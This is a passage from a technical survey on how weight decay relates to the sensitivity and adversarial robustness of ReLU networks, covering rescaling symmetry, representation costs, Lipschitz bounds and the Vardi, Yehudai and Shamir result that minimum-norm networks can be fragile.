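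One remedy is to measure paths instead of weights. A path runs from one input through the network to one output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so no product changes. The path norm is the norm of the list of these products. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a single forward pass computes the norm.

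In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. From any minimum with some curvature, they could rescale the layers to get a network that computes the same function at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. Both networks make the same predictions on new data, so measures of flatness that change under this rescaling cannot explain generalization on their own. The construction also works for convolutional networks and for some other activation functions, including leaky ReLU.

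The rescaling argument about curvature and generalization applies only partly to weight norm and robust accuracy. A large weight norm is not evidence that a network is fragile, because rescaling can increase the norm without changing the function. But for each function the network can compute, rescaling cannot reduce the norm below some minimum, and weight decay pushes the norm towards that minimum.

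### The cheapest version of each function

Neyshabur and colleagues had already suggested looking at the smallest value that a norm takes over all rescaled copies of a network. For weight decay on a network with one hidden layer, often called a two-layer network, this minimum has a simple formula. Write the network as f(x) = Σ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), summing over hidden neurons, and leave the biases out of the penalty. Each neuron then adds vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖² to the sum of squares, and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

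vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖² ≥ 2|vₖ|‖wₖ‖

The difference between the two sides is (|vₖ| − ‖wₖ‖)², so they are equal exactly when the input and output weights have the same length. Rescaling does not affect the right-hand side, and the choice c = √(|vₖ|/‖wₖ‖) makes the left-hand side equal to it. For the weights (10, 0.1), c is 0.1 and the result is (1, 1). The smallest sum of squares among all the rescaled copies is therefore

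2 Σ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖

Savarese, Evron and colleagues give this derivation in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) and credit the result to a 2014 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro.

If a network minimizes the training loss plus an L2 penalty, the input and output weight vectors of every positively homogeneous neuron must have equal length. Otherwise, rescaling the neuron would lower the penalty without changing the loss. *PathProx* (2022) states this as the Neural Balance Theorem, which holds for any positive penalty, and *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives it for any architecture. In a fully connected network, summing the squared lengths over one layer's neurons shows that neighbouring weight matrices must also have equal Frobenius norms.

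So at an optimum, weight decay penalizes a property of the function, though not in the same way as in a linear model. The penalty for a slope of s is s² in a linear model but 2|s| in a neuron, which behaves like an L1 penalty and tends to remove neurons entirely. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that some optimal network uses no more neurons than there are training examples, however wide the architecture.

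They also prove that training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay leads to the same optimal functions as training it with the penalty Σ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖, which is related to the path norm and does not change under the rescaling symmetry. At an optimum of a two-layer network, this penalty therefore gives no more robustness than weight decay. This is evidence against the symmetry being the reason that decay gives little robustness.

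Training may stop well short of the optimum. For a neuron without a bias, gradient descent with very small steps changes ‖w‖² and v² at the same rate, because multiplying w and dividing v by the same positive factor leaves the loss unchanged. Their difference therefore stays constant unless decay shrinks it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 37% of the difference remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. A network that starts badly unbalanced can finish a short run with much of its imbalance, and its weight norm is then larger than its function requires.

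### From the cost to the Lipschitz constant

The output of a ReLU never changes faster than its input. Moving x by a distance of 1 therefore changes the contribution of neuron k by at most |vₖ|‖wₖ‖, and adding up the neurons bounds the Lipschitz constant K of the whole network under L2 perturbations:

K ≤ Σ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ ≤ ½ Σ (vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²)

The second inequality holds for every two-layer ReLU network, balanced or not. If the squared weights sum to 2, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and any weights that produce the steep function in the table must have squares that sum to at least 98. The symmetry argument therefore shows only that we can't infer sensitivity from a large norm, because a small norm guarantees low sensitivity.

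The guarantee implies that an example with output margin m lies at least m divided by Σ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖ from the decision boundary. This is the two-layer counterpart of the 1/‖w‖ guarantee in a linear model.

Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks*, proves the same Lipschitz bound for infinitely wide networks. As in linear models, the norm on the input weights has to match the attack. Against an L∞ attacker, the relevant sum is Σ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖₁, the path norm computed with absolute values.

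### The same cost as a property of the function

The sum still refers to neurons. To find what weight decay prefers among functions, Savarese and colleagues define the representation cost of a function as half the smallest sum of squared weights with which a two-layer ReLU network can express it, allowing any number of neurons. For functions of one variable they prove that the cost equals

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

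The first term is the total amount by which the slope changes from left to right. It appears because a neuron is flat on one side of its kink and sloped on the other, so it changes the slope of f by |v||w| at a single point. The second term matters for nearly straight functions. For a line of slope a, the first term is zero, but building the line takes two neurons, a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(−x), whose values of |v||w| add up to 2|a|.

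In one dimension, weight decay therefore mostly penalizes bending rather than steepness. The Lipschitz bound still prevents a function with a small weight norm from being very steep, but a function with gentle slopes can require a large weight norm if it turns often.

Different functions can also fit the same data with the smallest possible weights. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons to fit the same ten points under a tiny L2 penalty. Both reached the smallest possible weight size, 4.35, but their curves were visibly different, because bending gradually between two points can require weights of exactly the same size as bending all at once.

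With more than one input, each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and the penalty adds up the bending over all hyperplanes. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) makes this exact using the Radon transform, which gives the integral of a function over every hyperplane. Parhi and Nowak show that finite-width neural networks minimize a penalty of this kind when they fit data.

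Both groups simplify the mathematics by adding an unpenalized linear term u·x. With that term, the function 1000x has zero penalty, although its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Ongie and colleagues show that the penalty is zero exactly when the function is affine (linear plus a constant). Weight decay therefore cannot bound a network's sensitivity if even one linear connection from input to output is exempt.

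Weight decay does penalize spikes. Ongie and colleagues prove that squeezing a function to a fraction ε of its width multiplies its penalty by 1/ε. A smooth bump in three dimensions with height 1 and radius 1 has a penalty of about 46, and squeezing it to a radius of 0.1 raises the penalty to about 460. The researchers consider this desirable, because otherwise the fit with the smallest penalty would be a set of spikes on the data points.

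This is a reason to expect weight decay to suppress small isolated pockets of the wrong class. It helps less against a boundary that runs close to many examples at once, as in the boundary-tilting account. A single neuron with a slope of 46 has the same weight decay penalty as one bump of radius 1, but the neuron can bring the boundary close to every example in the dataset.

### Why a bound on sensitivity is not a margin

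The symmetry argument proves that a network's weight norm alone does not determine its input-space margin. Weight decay can still affect robustness, because it favours functions that can be represented with a small weight norm, and a small norm limits the Lipschitz constant. How much robustness this provides depends on how tight the limit is, and it can be very loose.

Suppose 102 points lie at consecutive whole numbers on a line, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. The function with the lowest penalty that gives each point an output margin of 1 joins the values +1 and −1 with straight segments. Its slope is always 2 or −2 and changes by 4 at each of the 100 interior points, so the penalty is 400. The boundary crosses halfway between neighbours, 0.5 from each, which is the largest distance any classifier could achieve. The Lipschitz constant of 2 guarantees exactly this distance,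 while the penalty of 400 guarantees only 0.0025.

The general bound on the Lipschitz constant also gets looser as the input dimension d grows. For functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, Wojtowytsch proves a tighter bound, which for large d is about the cost divided by √(2πd). At the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, that divisor is about 70, so the general bound overstates the sensitivity of these functions at least 70-fold.

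The looseness of the guarantee matters because minimizing the weight penalty does not always lead to the function with the widest margins. Wojtowytsch gives an example in which the label is 1 at the origin and 0 at distance 1 or more, with no data in between. The function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that fits these labels is the cone max(1 − ‖x‖, 0), whose constant is 1. A network with two hidden layers can represent the cone, but no network with a single hidden layer and finite weights can. In three dimensions, among radially symmetric functions that fit the data, the one with the smallest penalty for a single hidden layer has a penalty of 16 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. As the dimension d grows, its penalty increases in proportion to d. Its Lipschitz constant increases at most in proportion to √d, and numerical solutions get steeper at the origin.

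If a classifier predicts the label 1 wherever the function exceeds ½, the decision boundary lies at distance 0.5 from the origin for the cone and at 0.33 for the function with the smallest weights. The cone has a crease along a sphere, but ReLU neurons can only crease a function along flat hyperplanes. The function with the smallest weights therefore has to level off smoothly before it reaches the sphere, so it must fall faster near the one example with label 1.

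## The case that depth weakens the link between weight norm and sensitivity

In a network with one hidden layer, half the sum of the squared weights is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With more layers, the bound is a product of one factor per layer, and it can exceed the network's actual sensitivity by many orders of magnitude. Deep networks with the same weight norm can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity. A deep network can also become much more sensitive with only a small increase in its weights, so weight decay does little to discourage sensitivity.

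### A product of norms

In a ReLU network with L weight matrices, the spectral norm s_ℓ of layer ℓ's matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm F_ℓ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. L2 weight decay shrinks S, the sum of the squared Frobenius norms over all layers.

A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. A perturbation of length ε therefore has length at most s₁ε after the first layer, s₂s₁ε after the second, and so on. For the Lipschitz constant K of the whole network, this gives

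K ≤ s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L ≤ F₁ · F₂ ⋯ F_L ≤ (S/L)^(L/2)

Ongie and Parhi (2026) use this chain in *Representation Costs in Data Science* to connect weight decay with the functions that deep networks compute. When L = 2, the last expression is half the sum of squares, as before.

A small enough norm still guarantees low sensitivity at any depth, because K is at most 1 whenever S is at most L. Above that level, the guarantee weakens quickly. If the squared Frobenius norm averages 4 per layer, the upper bound on K is 4 for two layers and 1,024 for ten.

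The first inequality is loose because a layer may be unable to produce the vector that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one matrix keeps the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and sets the second to zero, and the next matrix does the opposite. Both have spectral norm 1, but their product is zero. ReLUs loosen the inequality further because inactive neurons output zero.

The second inequality is loose because the Frobenius norm depends on every singular value and the spectral norm only on the largest. The 100-by-100 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. A 100-by-100 matrix with 0.1 in every entry also has Frobenius norm 10, but it has rank one and stretches any vector with equal entries by a factor of 10. If a network consists of five copies of either matrix with ReLUs in between, its squared weights sum to 500, so weight decay penalizes the two networks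 equally. The identity network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the other network, all five layers stretch the same direction and the ReLUs leave positive vectors unchanged, so a perturbation in that direction grows by a factor of 100,000.

The last inequality compares a geometric mean with an arithmetic mean, and the two are equal when all layers have the same Frobenius norm. Fully connected networks meet this condition at an optimum of the L2 penalty, so this step loosens the bound the least.

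### The price of a steep function

The reverse question is how much weight a given function needs. Deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, allow an exact answer. Such a network can only compute a linear map A, the product of its weight matrices. Its representation cost is the smallest S with which L layers can produce A, and it equals

L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

where the σ's are the singular values of A. Ongie and Parhi credit the result to work on matrix factorization.

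The first half of the proof constructs the layers. Any matrix is a rotation or reflection, then a stretch by the singular values along separate axes, then another rotation or reflection. The construction gives each layer the L-th root of the stretch and puts the rotations or reflections into the first and last layers, where they don't affect the Frobenius norm. Each layer then contributes the sum in brackets. The second half uses a version of Hölder's inequality for singular values to show that this sum is at most (F₁ ⋯ F_L)^(2/L), which is at most S/L.

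At depth 1, the smallest squared weight norm with which a linear network can represent a matrix A is the squared Frobenius norm of A. At depth 2 it is twice the sum of A's singular values. As depth increases, each nonzero singular value is raised to a power closer to zero and contributes almost the same amount whatever its size. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) expands this minimum for large depth L as L times the rank of A, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values, plus terms that vanish as L grows. In a very deep linear network, weight decay therefore mostly penalizes the number of directions the map uses, and the penalty grows only logarithmically with their steepness.

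With a single output, A is one weight vector w, its only singular value is ‖w‖₂, and the cost is L‖w‖₂^(2/L).

| Depth | Cost of ‖w‖₂ = 1 | Cost of ‖w‖₂ = 10 | Cost of ‖w‖₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.8 | 25.1 |

Raising ‖w‖₂ from 10 to 100 multiplies the penalty by 100 at depth 1 but increases it by only 58% at depth 10. Below a norm of 1, the absolute change is larger at depth 10, where reducing ‖w‖₂ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the penalty by 3.7, compared with 0.99 at depth 1. Depth therefore reduces the extra penalty for a steep function over a moderate one, but increases the penalty for having even a small slope.

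Increasing the penalty coefficient does not simply compensate for this. For the earlier single training example with target 1, ridge regression gives a slope of 1/(1 + λ). A ten-layer linear network minimizes (1 − a)² plus λ times the smallest squared weight norm that produces the slope a. Its best slope falls only from 1 to 8/9 as λ rises to about 0.10 and then jumps to zero, so no value of λ gives an optimal slope of one half. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) makes the related point that with more than two layers the all-zero network is always a local minimum of the penalized loss. Tanay and Griffin's argument for weight decay relies on heavy shrinkage to move the boundary towards the class means, and in this example depth removes the solutions with heavy shrinkage.

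In a linear network with one output, the penalty rises with ‖w‖₂ at every depth, so depth doesn't change how the penalty ranks solutions. The shortest w that fits the data is the same in a ten-layer linear network as in a linear model. If the loss is convex, every optimum of the deep penalized problem also solves the one-layer problem for some other penalty strength, because no vector of the same length or shorter has a lower loss.

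Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved a counterpart for training without a penalty. On linearly separable data with the exponential loss, gradient descent on a fully connected linear network with one output converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin, whatever the depth. So depth alone doesn't break the equivalence between small norm and large margin. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

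### What changes the order of solutions

Several outputs are enough for depth to weaken the link between weight norm and sensitivity. Suppose there are ten classes with one training example each, and the examples are the ten unit coordinate vectors (example 1 is (1, 0, …, 0), and so on). One linear classifier scores each class by its own coordinate minus the average of all ten. A second arranges the classes evenly around a circle, 36° apart, and scores class i on example j as 5.24 times the cosine of the angle between classes i and j. Both give every example an output margin of 1.

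| | Separate coordinates | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero singular values | 1, nine times | 26.2, twice |
| Cost at depth 1 | 9 | 1,371 |
| Cost at depth 2 | 18 | 105 |
| Cost at depth 4 | 36 | 41 |
| Cost at depth 5 | 45 | 37 |
| Cost at depth 10 | 90 | 38 |
| L2 distance from each example to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Weight decay penalizes the circle more than the other classifier in networks with up to four layers, but less in networks with five or more, even though the circle puts the boundary five times closer to every example. A third classifier may have a lower penalty than either, but depth alone reverses the ranking of these two.

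A similar trade holds for ReLU networks. Ongie and Parhi show that multiplying a function by α multiplies the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent it by |α|^(2/L), because each layer's weights need to grow only by a factor of |α|^(1/L). They also bound how steep a function can be in several directions at once. Suppose a ten-layer network's squared weights sum to 20. At any input, its steepest direction can have a slope of up to 32, but the product of its two largest slopes is at most 1. The same sum of squared weights allows one direction with slope 32 or two with slope 1, and an attacker needs only one steep direction.

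They also prove that, with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions of cost 1 can have a cost above 1. This cannot happen with a norm, so weight decay on deep networks generally lacks the matching attack that duality gives in linear models.

Convolution changes the order even with one output. Gunasekar and colleagues studied linear networks with L − 1 convolutional layers, whose filters were as wide as the input, and one fully connected layer. Gradient descent on these networks favours linear maps with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, which respond to few frequencies, and this preference strengthens with depth. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) derives a similar preference from an explicit L2 penalty on the layers.

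With two layers, the sum of the classifier's absolute Fourier coefficients ends up small. By the dual-norm argument, that is the right quantity to minimize against an attacker who can change every frequency by up to ε, but not against one with an L2 budget. Suppose a single training image has two pixels and Fourier coefficients 2 and 1. The L2 max-margin classifier uses both frequencies and puts the boundary at distance 2.24 from the image, while the convolutional solution uses only the stronger frequency and puts it at distance 2. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) concludes more generally that architecture affects robustness even when every model compared is linear.

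The nonlinearity can have the same effect. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) adds linear layers to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and studies the smallest weight penalty needed to represent a function. For functions of one variable, the new penalty is the old one raised to the power 2/L, and the smallest-norm fit stays the same. With several input variables, the penalty also depends on how many directions the neurons' weight vectors span, and the ranking of solutions by penalty can change.

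### Overestimating the attacker

A weight penalty overestimates the attacker's effect even more in networks with hidden layers, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. For example, in a network with two hidden neurons, whose input weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and whose output weights are both 1, an L∞ attack of size ε can change each neuron's input by 2ε. A penalty that adds up the neurons' changes therefore allows for an output change of 4ε. But the attacker can change the output by at most 2ε, because raising the second coordinate raises one neuron's input and lowers the other's.

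Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but had no regularizing benefit.

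This experiment is weaker evidence than the argument it supports. Maxout units have the same rescaling symmetry as ReLUs, so a network could in principle avoid a penalty applied only to its first layer. The network may therefore have gotten stuck at 5% error because it was hard to optimize. But smaller coefficients also failed, which suggests that the factor by which the penalty overestimates the damage varies from one network to another, since a smaller coefficient would correct for a constant factor.

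### How large the gap is in practice

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives a good upper bound with a method called LipSDP. The method uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, and expresses this as a quadratic inequality on each neuron's input and output. It then solves a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem, to find the smallest upper bound K that it can certify from these inequalities and the weights.

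Fazlyab and colleagues applied it to networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to more than 97% test accuracy. The certified bounds were very close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which is the sensitivity the network would have if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged. They treat this norm as a lower bound on the true constant and conclude that the two are nearly equal, but it isn't always a lower bound for ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The true constants were still no higher than about this norm, so multiplying the layers' separate norms overstates the sensitivity by at least the amount lost to misalignment between layers.

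*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest polynomial-time method, but one that is still much harder to scale than the norm product despite recent progress.

For large networks, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used two simpler measurements to bound the Lipschitz constant. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower bound is the observed sensitivity, the network's steepest slope at any training example. To see where the true value falls between these bounds, they trained a small classifier on 45 points in the plane and measured its slope at a million locations. The upper bound was 389, the steepest slope they found was 144, and the steepest slope at a training point was 136. The network was steepest near the decision boundary,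 and some training points lay close to it.

For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an ordinary weight decay of 0.0001, the norm product exceeded the observed sensitivity by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around 10²⁷ before training. Part of the gap comes from skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block plus its skip connection is 2, so 16 such blocks contribute a factor of 65,536. Batch normalization layers also enter the product, so the weight matrices alone do not account for the gap.

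The observed sensitivity could greatly underestimate the network's sensitivity if the network were much steeper away from the training images. Khromov and Singh checked this with ResNet-18. The steepest slope at any ImageNet training image was about 280. Averaging the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in pairs shifted the slopes upwards by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the training examples with PGD changed the steepest slope only slightly.

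A slope of 280 is still large enough for an attacker to exploit. A normalized ImageNet image has about 150,000 values and a length of roughly 390. If the slope held over the whole perturbation, a perturbation with 0.1% of that length would move the outputs for the steepest image by about 110, far more than ordinary differences between class scores. The looseness of the norm product means that deep networks are far less sensitive than their weight norms would allow, but not that they are robust.

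A loose bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true sensitivity. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws to the late stages of training, where the exponents measure how fast each quantity grew with the number of epochs.

| Network and data | Norm product | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST1D | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
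| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 |

In the two smaller networks, the norm product and the observed sensitivity grew at similar rates during training. In ResNet-50, doubling the number of epochs would multiply the norm product by about 160 but the observed sensitivity by only 1.4. These three networks differ in architecture and dataset as well as depth. A cleaner comparison used fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals. From two layers on, doubling the depth of the trained networks multiplied the norm product by about 10 but the observed sensitivity by only about 4.

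Theory explains the gap best for untrained networks. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, consider Gaussian weights scaled so that each layer preserves the length of its input on average. A square layer with 1,000 neurons and such weights has a Frobenius norm of about 45 and a spectral norm of about 2.8. Ten such layers give a Frobenius product of about 3 × 10¹⁶ and a spectral product of about 33,000. Dirksen and colleagues prove that, for networks without biases, the L2 Lipschitz constant is within a constant factor of √(d · ln(eL)), where d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only 1.8. Earlier upper bounds for L2 mostly grew exponentially with depth.

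The theorem covers only random weights, and it requires the width to grow at least as fast as d times the sixth power of the depth, a width that practical networks don't have. Training can align the layers, and alignment turns a large norm into a large slope. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, which started from a different initialization, the observed sensitivity fell with depth before training and rose with depth afterwards.

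A standard attention layer in a transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on its input. Its slope therefore has no finite limit over unrestricted inputs, and no product of weight norms can bound it. For this reason, Khromov and Singh could report only observed sensitivities for a vision transformer.

The link between weight norm and sensitivity is weak in the networks where it could be measured, but it still exists. When ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay coefficients from 0 to 0.0025, its observed sensitivity fell as decay increased, with some noise. As in a linear model, lower sensitivity improves robustness only if the output margin doesn't shrink along with it.

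Sensitivity can also change while the norms barely change. Khromov and Singh trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on MNIST1D and added the observed sensitivity to the training loss, recomputing it over the whole training set every epoch. Test loss improved, and the product of the spectral norms barely changed. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity as well. The MNIST networks that Fazlyab and colleagues trained on PGD perturbations had lower certified Lipschitz bounds than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture, and still classified at least 95% of digits correctly.

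## The case that the smallest-norm network can be the fragile one

Weight decay's loose control over sensitivity makes it a weak defence, but a preference for small weights can also do harm, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They describe datasets that a two-layer ReLU network can classify robustly, and prove that training on those datasets favours fragile networks. On such data, a penalty on the weights pushes training away from the robust solution.

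### The parameter-space margin problem

The problem that a support vector machine solves extends to a network by replacing the weight vector with θ, the list of all the network's weights and biases:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Minimizing the norm subject to an output margin of at least 1 is equivalent to maximizing the parameter-space margin if the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all of θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, and two-layer networks are homogeneous even with biases. If a network of unit norm has a smallest output margin of γ, scaling θ to a norm of γ^(−1/L) makes that margin 1, so a larger parameter-space margin means a smaller norm.

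For a linear model, the smallest-norm solution is also the linear classifier whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest example. For a deeper network, the minimum-norm problem involves output margins and weight norms, but not the distances between inputs and the boundary.

### How training reaches its solutions

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that, as the weight decay coefficient goes to zero, the parameter-space margin of the network that minimizes the penalized loss converges to the largest possible value. The result holds for homogeneous networks of any depth or width. When the coefficient is tiny, this network gives every training example a large output margin, and its loss is roughly exp(−m), where m is the smallest of these margins. A two-layer network needs a squared norm of 100 to reach m = 10 if its parameter-space margin is 0.1, and 200 if it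 is 0.05, so the first network has the smaller penalty.

They present this as an argument for weight decay because a large parameter-space margin gives a better bound on the error on new data. In their simulation with 200 training examples, a small L2 penalty raised both the margin and the test accuracy.

Training without weight decay has a similar tendency, which researchers call the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic loss and similar losses. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their initial values become negligible, and the weights are then nearly a sum of past gradients. Each example contributes to the gradient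 roughly in proportion to exp(−its output margin), so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the sum.

Lyu and Li prove that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, also called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Scaled so that the smallest output margin is 1, the weights satisfy

θ = Σ aᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ), with aᵢ ≥ 0, and aᵢ = 0 unless example i has an output margin of exactly 1

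where the gradient is with respect to the weights. A stationary point need not be the smallest-norm solution, or even a local optimum.

A fixed amount of weight decay leads to nearly the same equation. Setting the gradient of the penalized loss to zero gives the same sum, where aᵢ is the steepness of the loss on example i divided by the decay coefficient. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses these equations to identify a network's training examples, makes the same observation. Unlike in the earlier equation, every example has a positive aᵢ, though examples with larger margins have smaller ones.

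### A robust network and a smaller fragile one

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a dataset of d inputs in d dimensions, where d is even. Input xᵢ has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length √d. The first half have label +1 and the second half −1.

The robust network has one neuron per example. Neuron j has input weights 2xⱼ/d, bias −1 and output weight yⱼ. On its own example the neuron receives 2 − 1 = 1, and on every other example it receives 0 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0. Every example therefore has an output margin of 1. An example must move at least √d/2 to activate another neuron or switch off its own, so no shorter perturbation changes the sign of the score.

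The fragile network has the same neurons, but with input weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Each neuron still outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on the others. On the others, however, its input is now exactly at the threshold where it begins to respond. An attacker can flip the classification of a positive example by raising all d/2 coordinates that belong to negative examples by 4/√d each. Each negative neuron then outputs only 4/d, but together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, whatever the dimension.

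At d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the inputs have length 55.4. The robust network withstands perturbations up to length 27.7, while a perturbation of length 2.83 reverses the fragile network's score. The gap is larger when measured by the distance at which the score reaches zero, which is 1.41 for the fragile network.

The fragile network has smaller weights and biases, so it has the lower objective value in the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues give both networks output weights of 1 and much smaller input weights, so rescaling the neurons could lower the norm of either. Many training setups also exempt biases from weight decay, and the robust network depends on its biases. The fragile network still has the smaller norm with balanced layers and exempt biases. The minimum sum of squared weights is then 2 Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which is 4√d for the robust network and 2√d for the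 fragile one.

A network with two neurons can fit the data with a far smaller norm than either of these. One neuron's input weights are the sum of the positive inputs divided by d, and the other's are the sum of the negative inputs divided by d. The following figures are for d = 3,072.

| | Robust network | Fragile network | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases, as written | 6,148 | 3,073 | 3 |
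| The same, after balancing | 6,148 | 111 | 2.8 |
| Sum of squared weights only, after balancing | 222 | 111 | 2.8 |
| Distance to the boundary that this last norm guarantees | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| Actual distance at which the score reaches zero | 27.7 | 1.41 | 1 |

The two-neuron network has a small norm because each neuron responds to several inputs. A neuron that responds equally to n perpendicular inputs needs a weight vector only √n times as long as a neuron that responds to one of them, while n separate neurons need weight vectors with n times the total length. Responding to several inputs also makes the network easier to attack, because an attacker can move a little along all of them at once and change the score by the sum of the effects.

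No network without biases can fit these examples with a smaller norm. The d/2 positive examples need a total response of at least d/2 from the positive neurons. Each neuron contributes at most |v|‖w‖ times d/√2, the length of the examples' sum, so the positive neurons must have Σ|v|‖w‖ of at least 1/√2. The same holds for the negative neurons. Since v² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|v|‖w‖ for each neuron, the sum of squared weights is at least 2√2, or about 2.8.

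If the penalty exempts biases, a network can reduce it to 2 by computing a linear function on the training data, with weights Σ yᵢxᵢ/d. This is the linear classifier with the largest L2 margin on this dataset, and it puts every example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weight decay has in a sense done what the linear theory predicts, since no linear classifier is more robust here. But the network could have used its neurons to compute a nonlinear boundary more than 27 times as far away.

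Increasing the decay coefficient does not help in this case. All the examples play the same role, so a stronger penalty lowers their scores equally and the boundary stays where it is until the weights collapse to zero.

The last two rows of the table show where the argument for small norms goes wrong. As the weight norm shrinks, the guaranteed distance grows but the actual distance shrinks. The norm adds up all the neurons as if an attacker could exploit them together, but near any one example the robust network has only one active neuron. Even an exact penalty on the Lipschitz constant would rank the first two networks wrongly, because the robust network has a slope of 2 far from the data, where all its neurons are active, while the fragile network's slope is never above 1.

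### The general theorem

An example with two hand-built networks does not show what training finds. Vardi and colleagues' main theorem covers every two-layer ReLU network that is a stationary point of the margin problem, with biases included in the norm. It needs three conditions:

- The m training inputs all have length √d.
- Each label makes up at least a fraction c of the examples.
- The inputs are few and nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

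Under these conditions, a single vector z, a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, can flip the network's prediction on every training example. Subtracting z from any positive example gives a score of −1 or lower, and adding z to any negative example gives a score of 1 or higher. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)).

They also prove that a robust network exists whenever the inner products are at most cd for some constant c < 1. Like the robust network above, it has one neuron for each example, and only perturbations of length proportional to √d can flip its predictions. If m is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded as d grows, the adversarial perturbation has constant length, while the perturbation needed to flip the robust network's predictions grows with √d. For random inputs, p is around √d · log d, so the theorem covers only about √d/log d examples, and the adversarial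 perturbation has length about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof starts from the stationarity equation. For neuron j it gives

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ aᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ aᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and somewhere in between if the example sits exactly at the threshold. A neuron with a positive output weight is thus a sum of positive examples minus a sum of negative ones, and a neuron with a negative output weight is the reverse.

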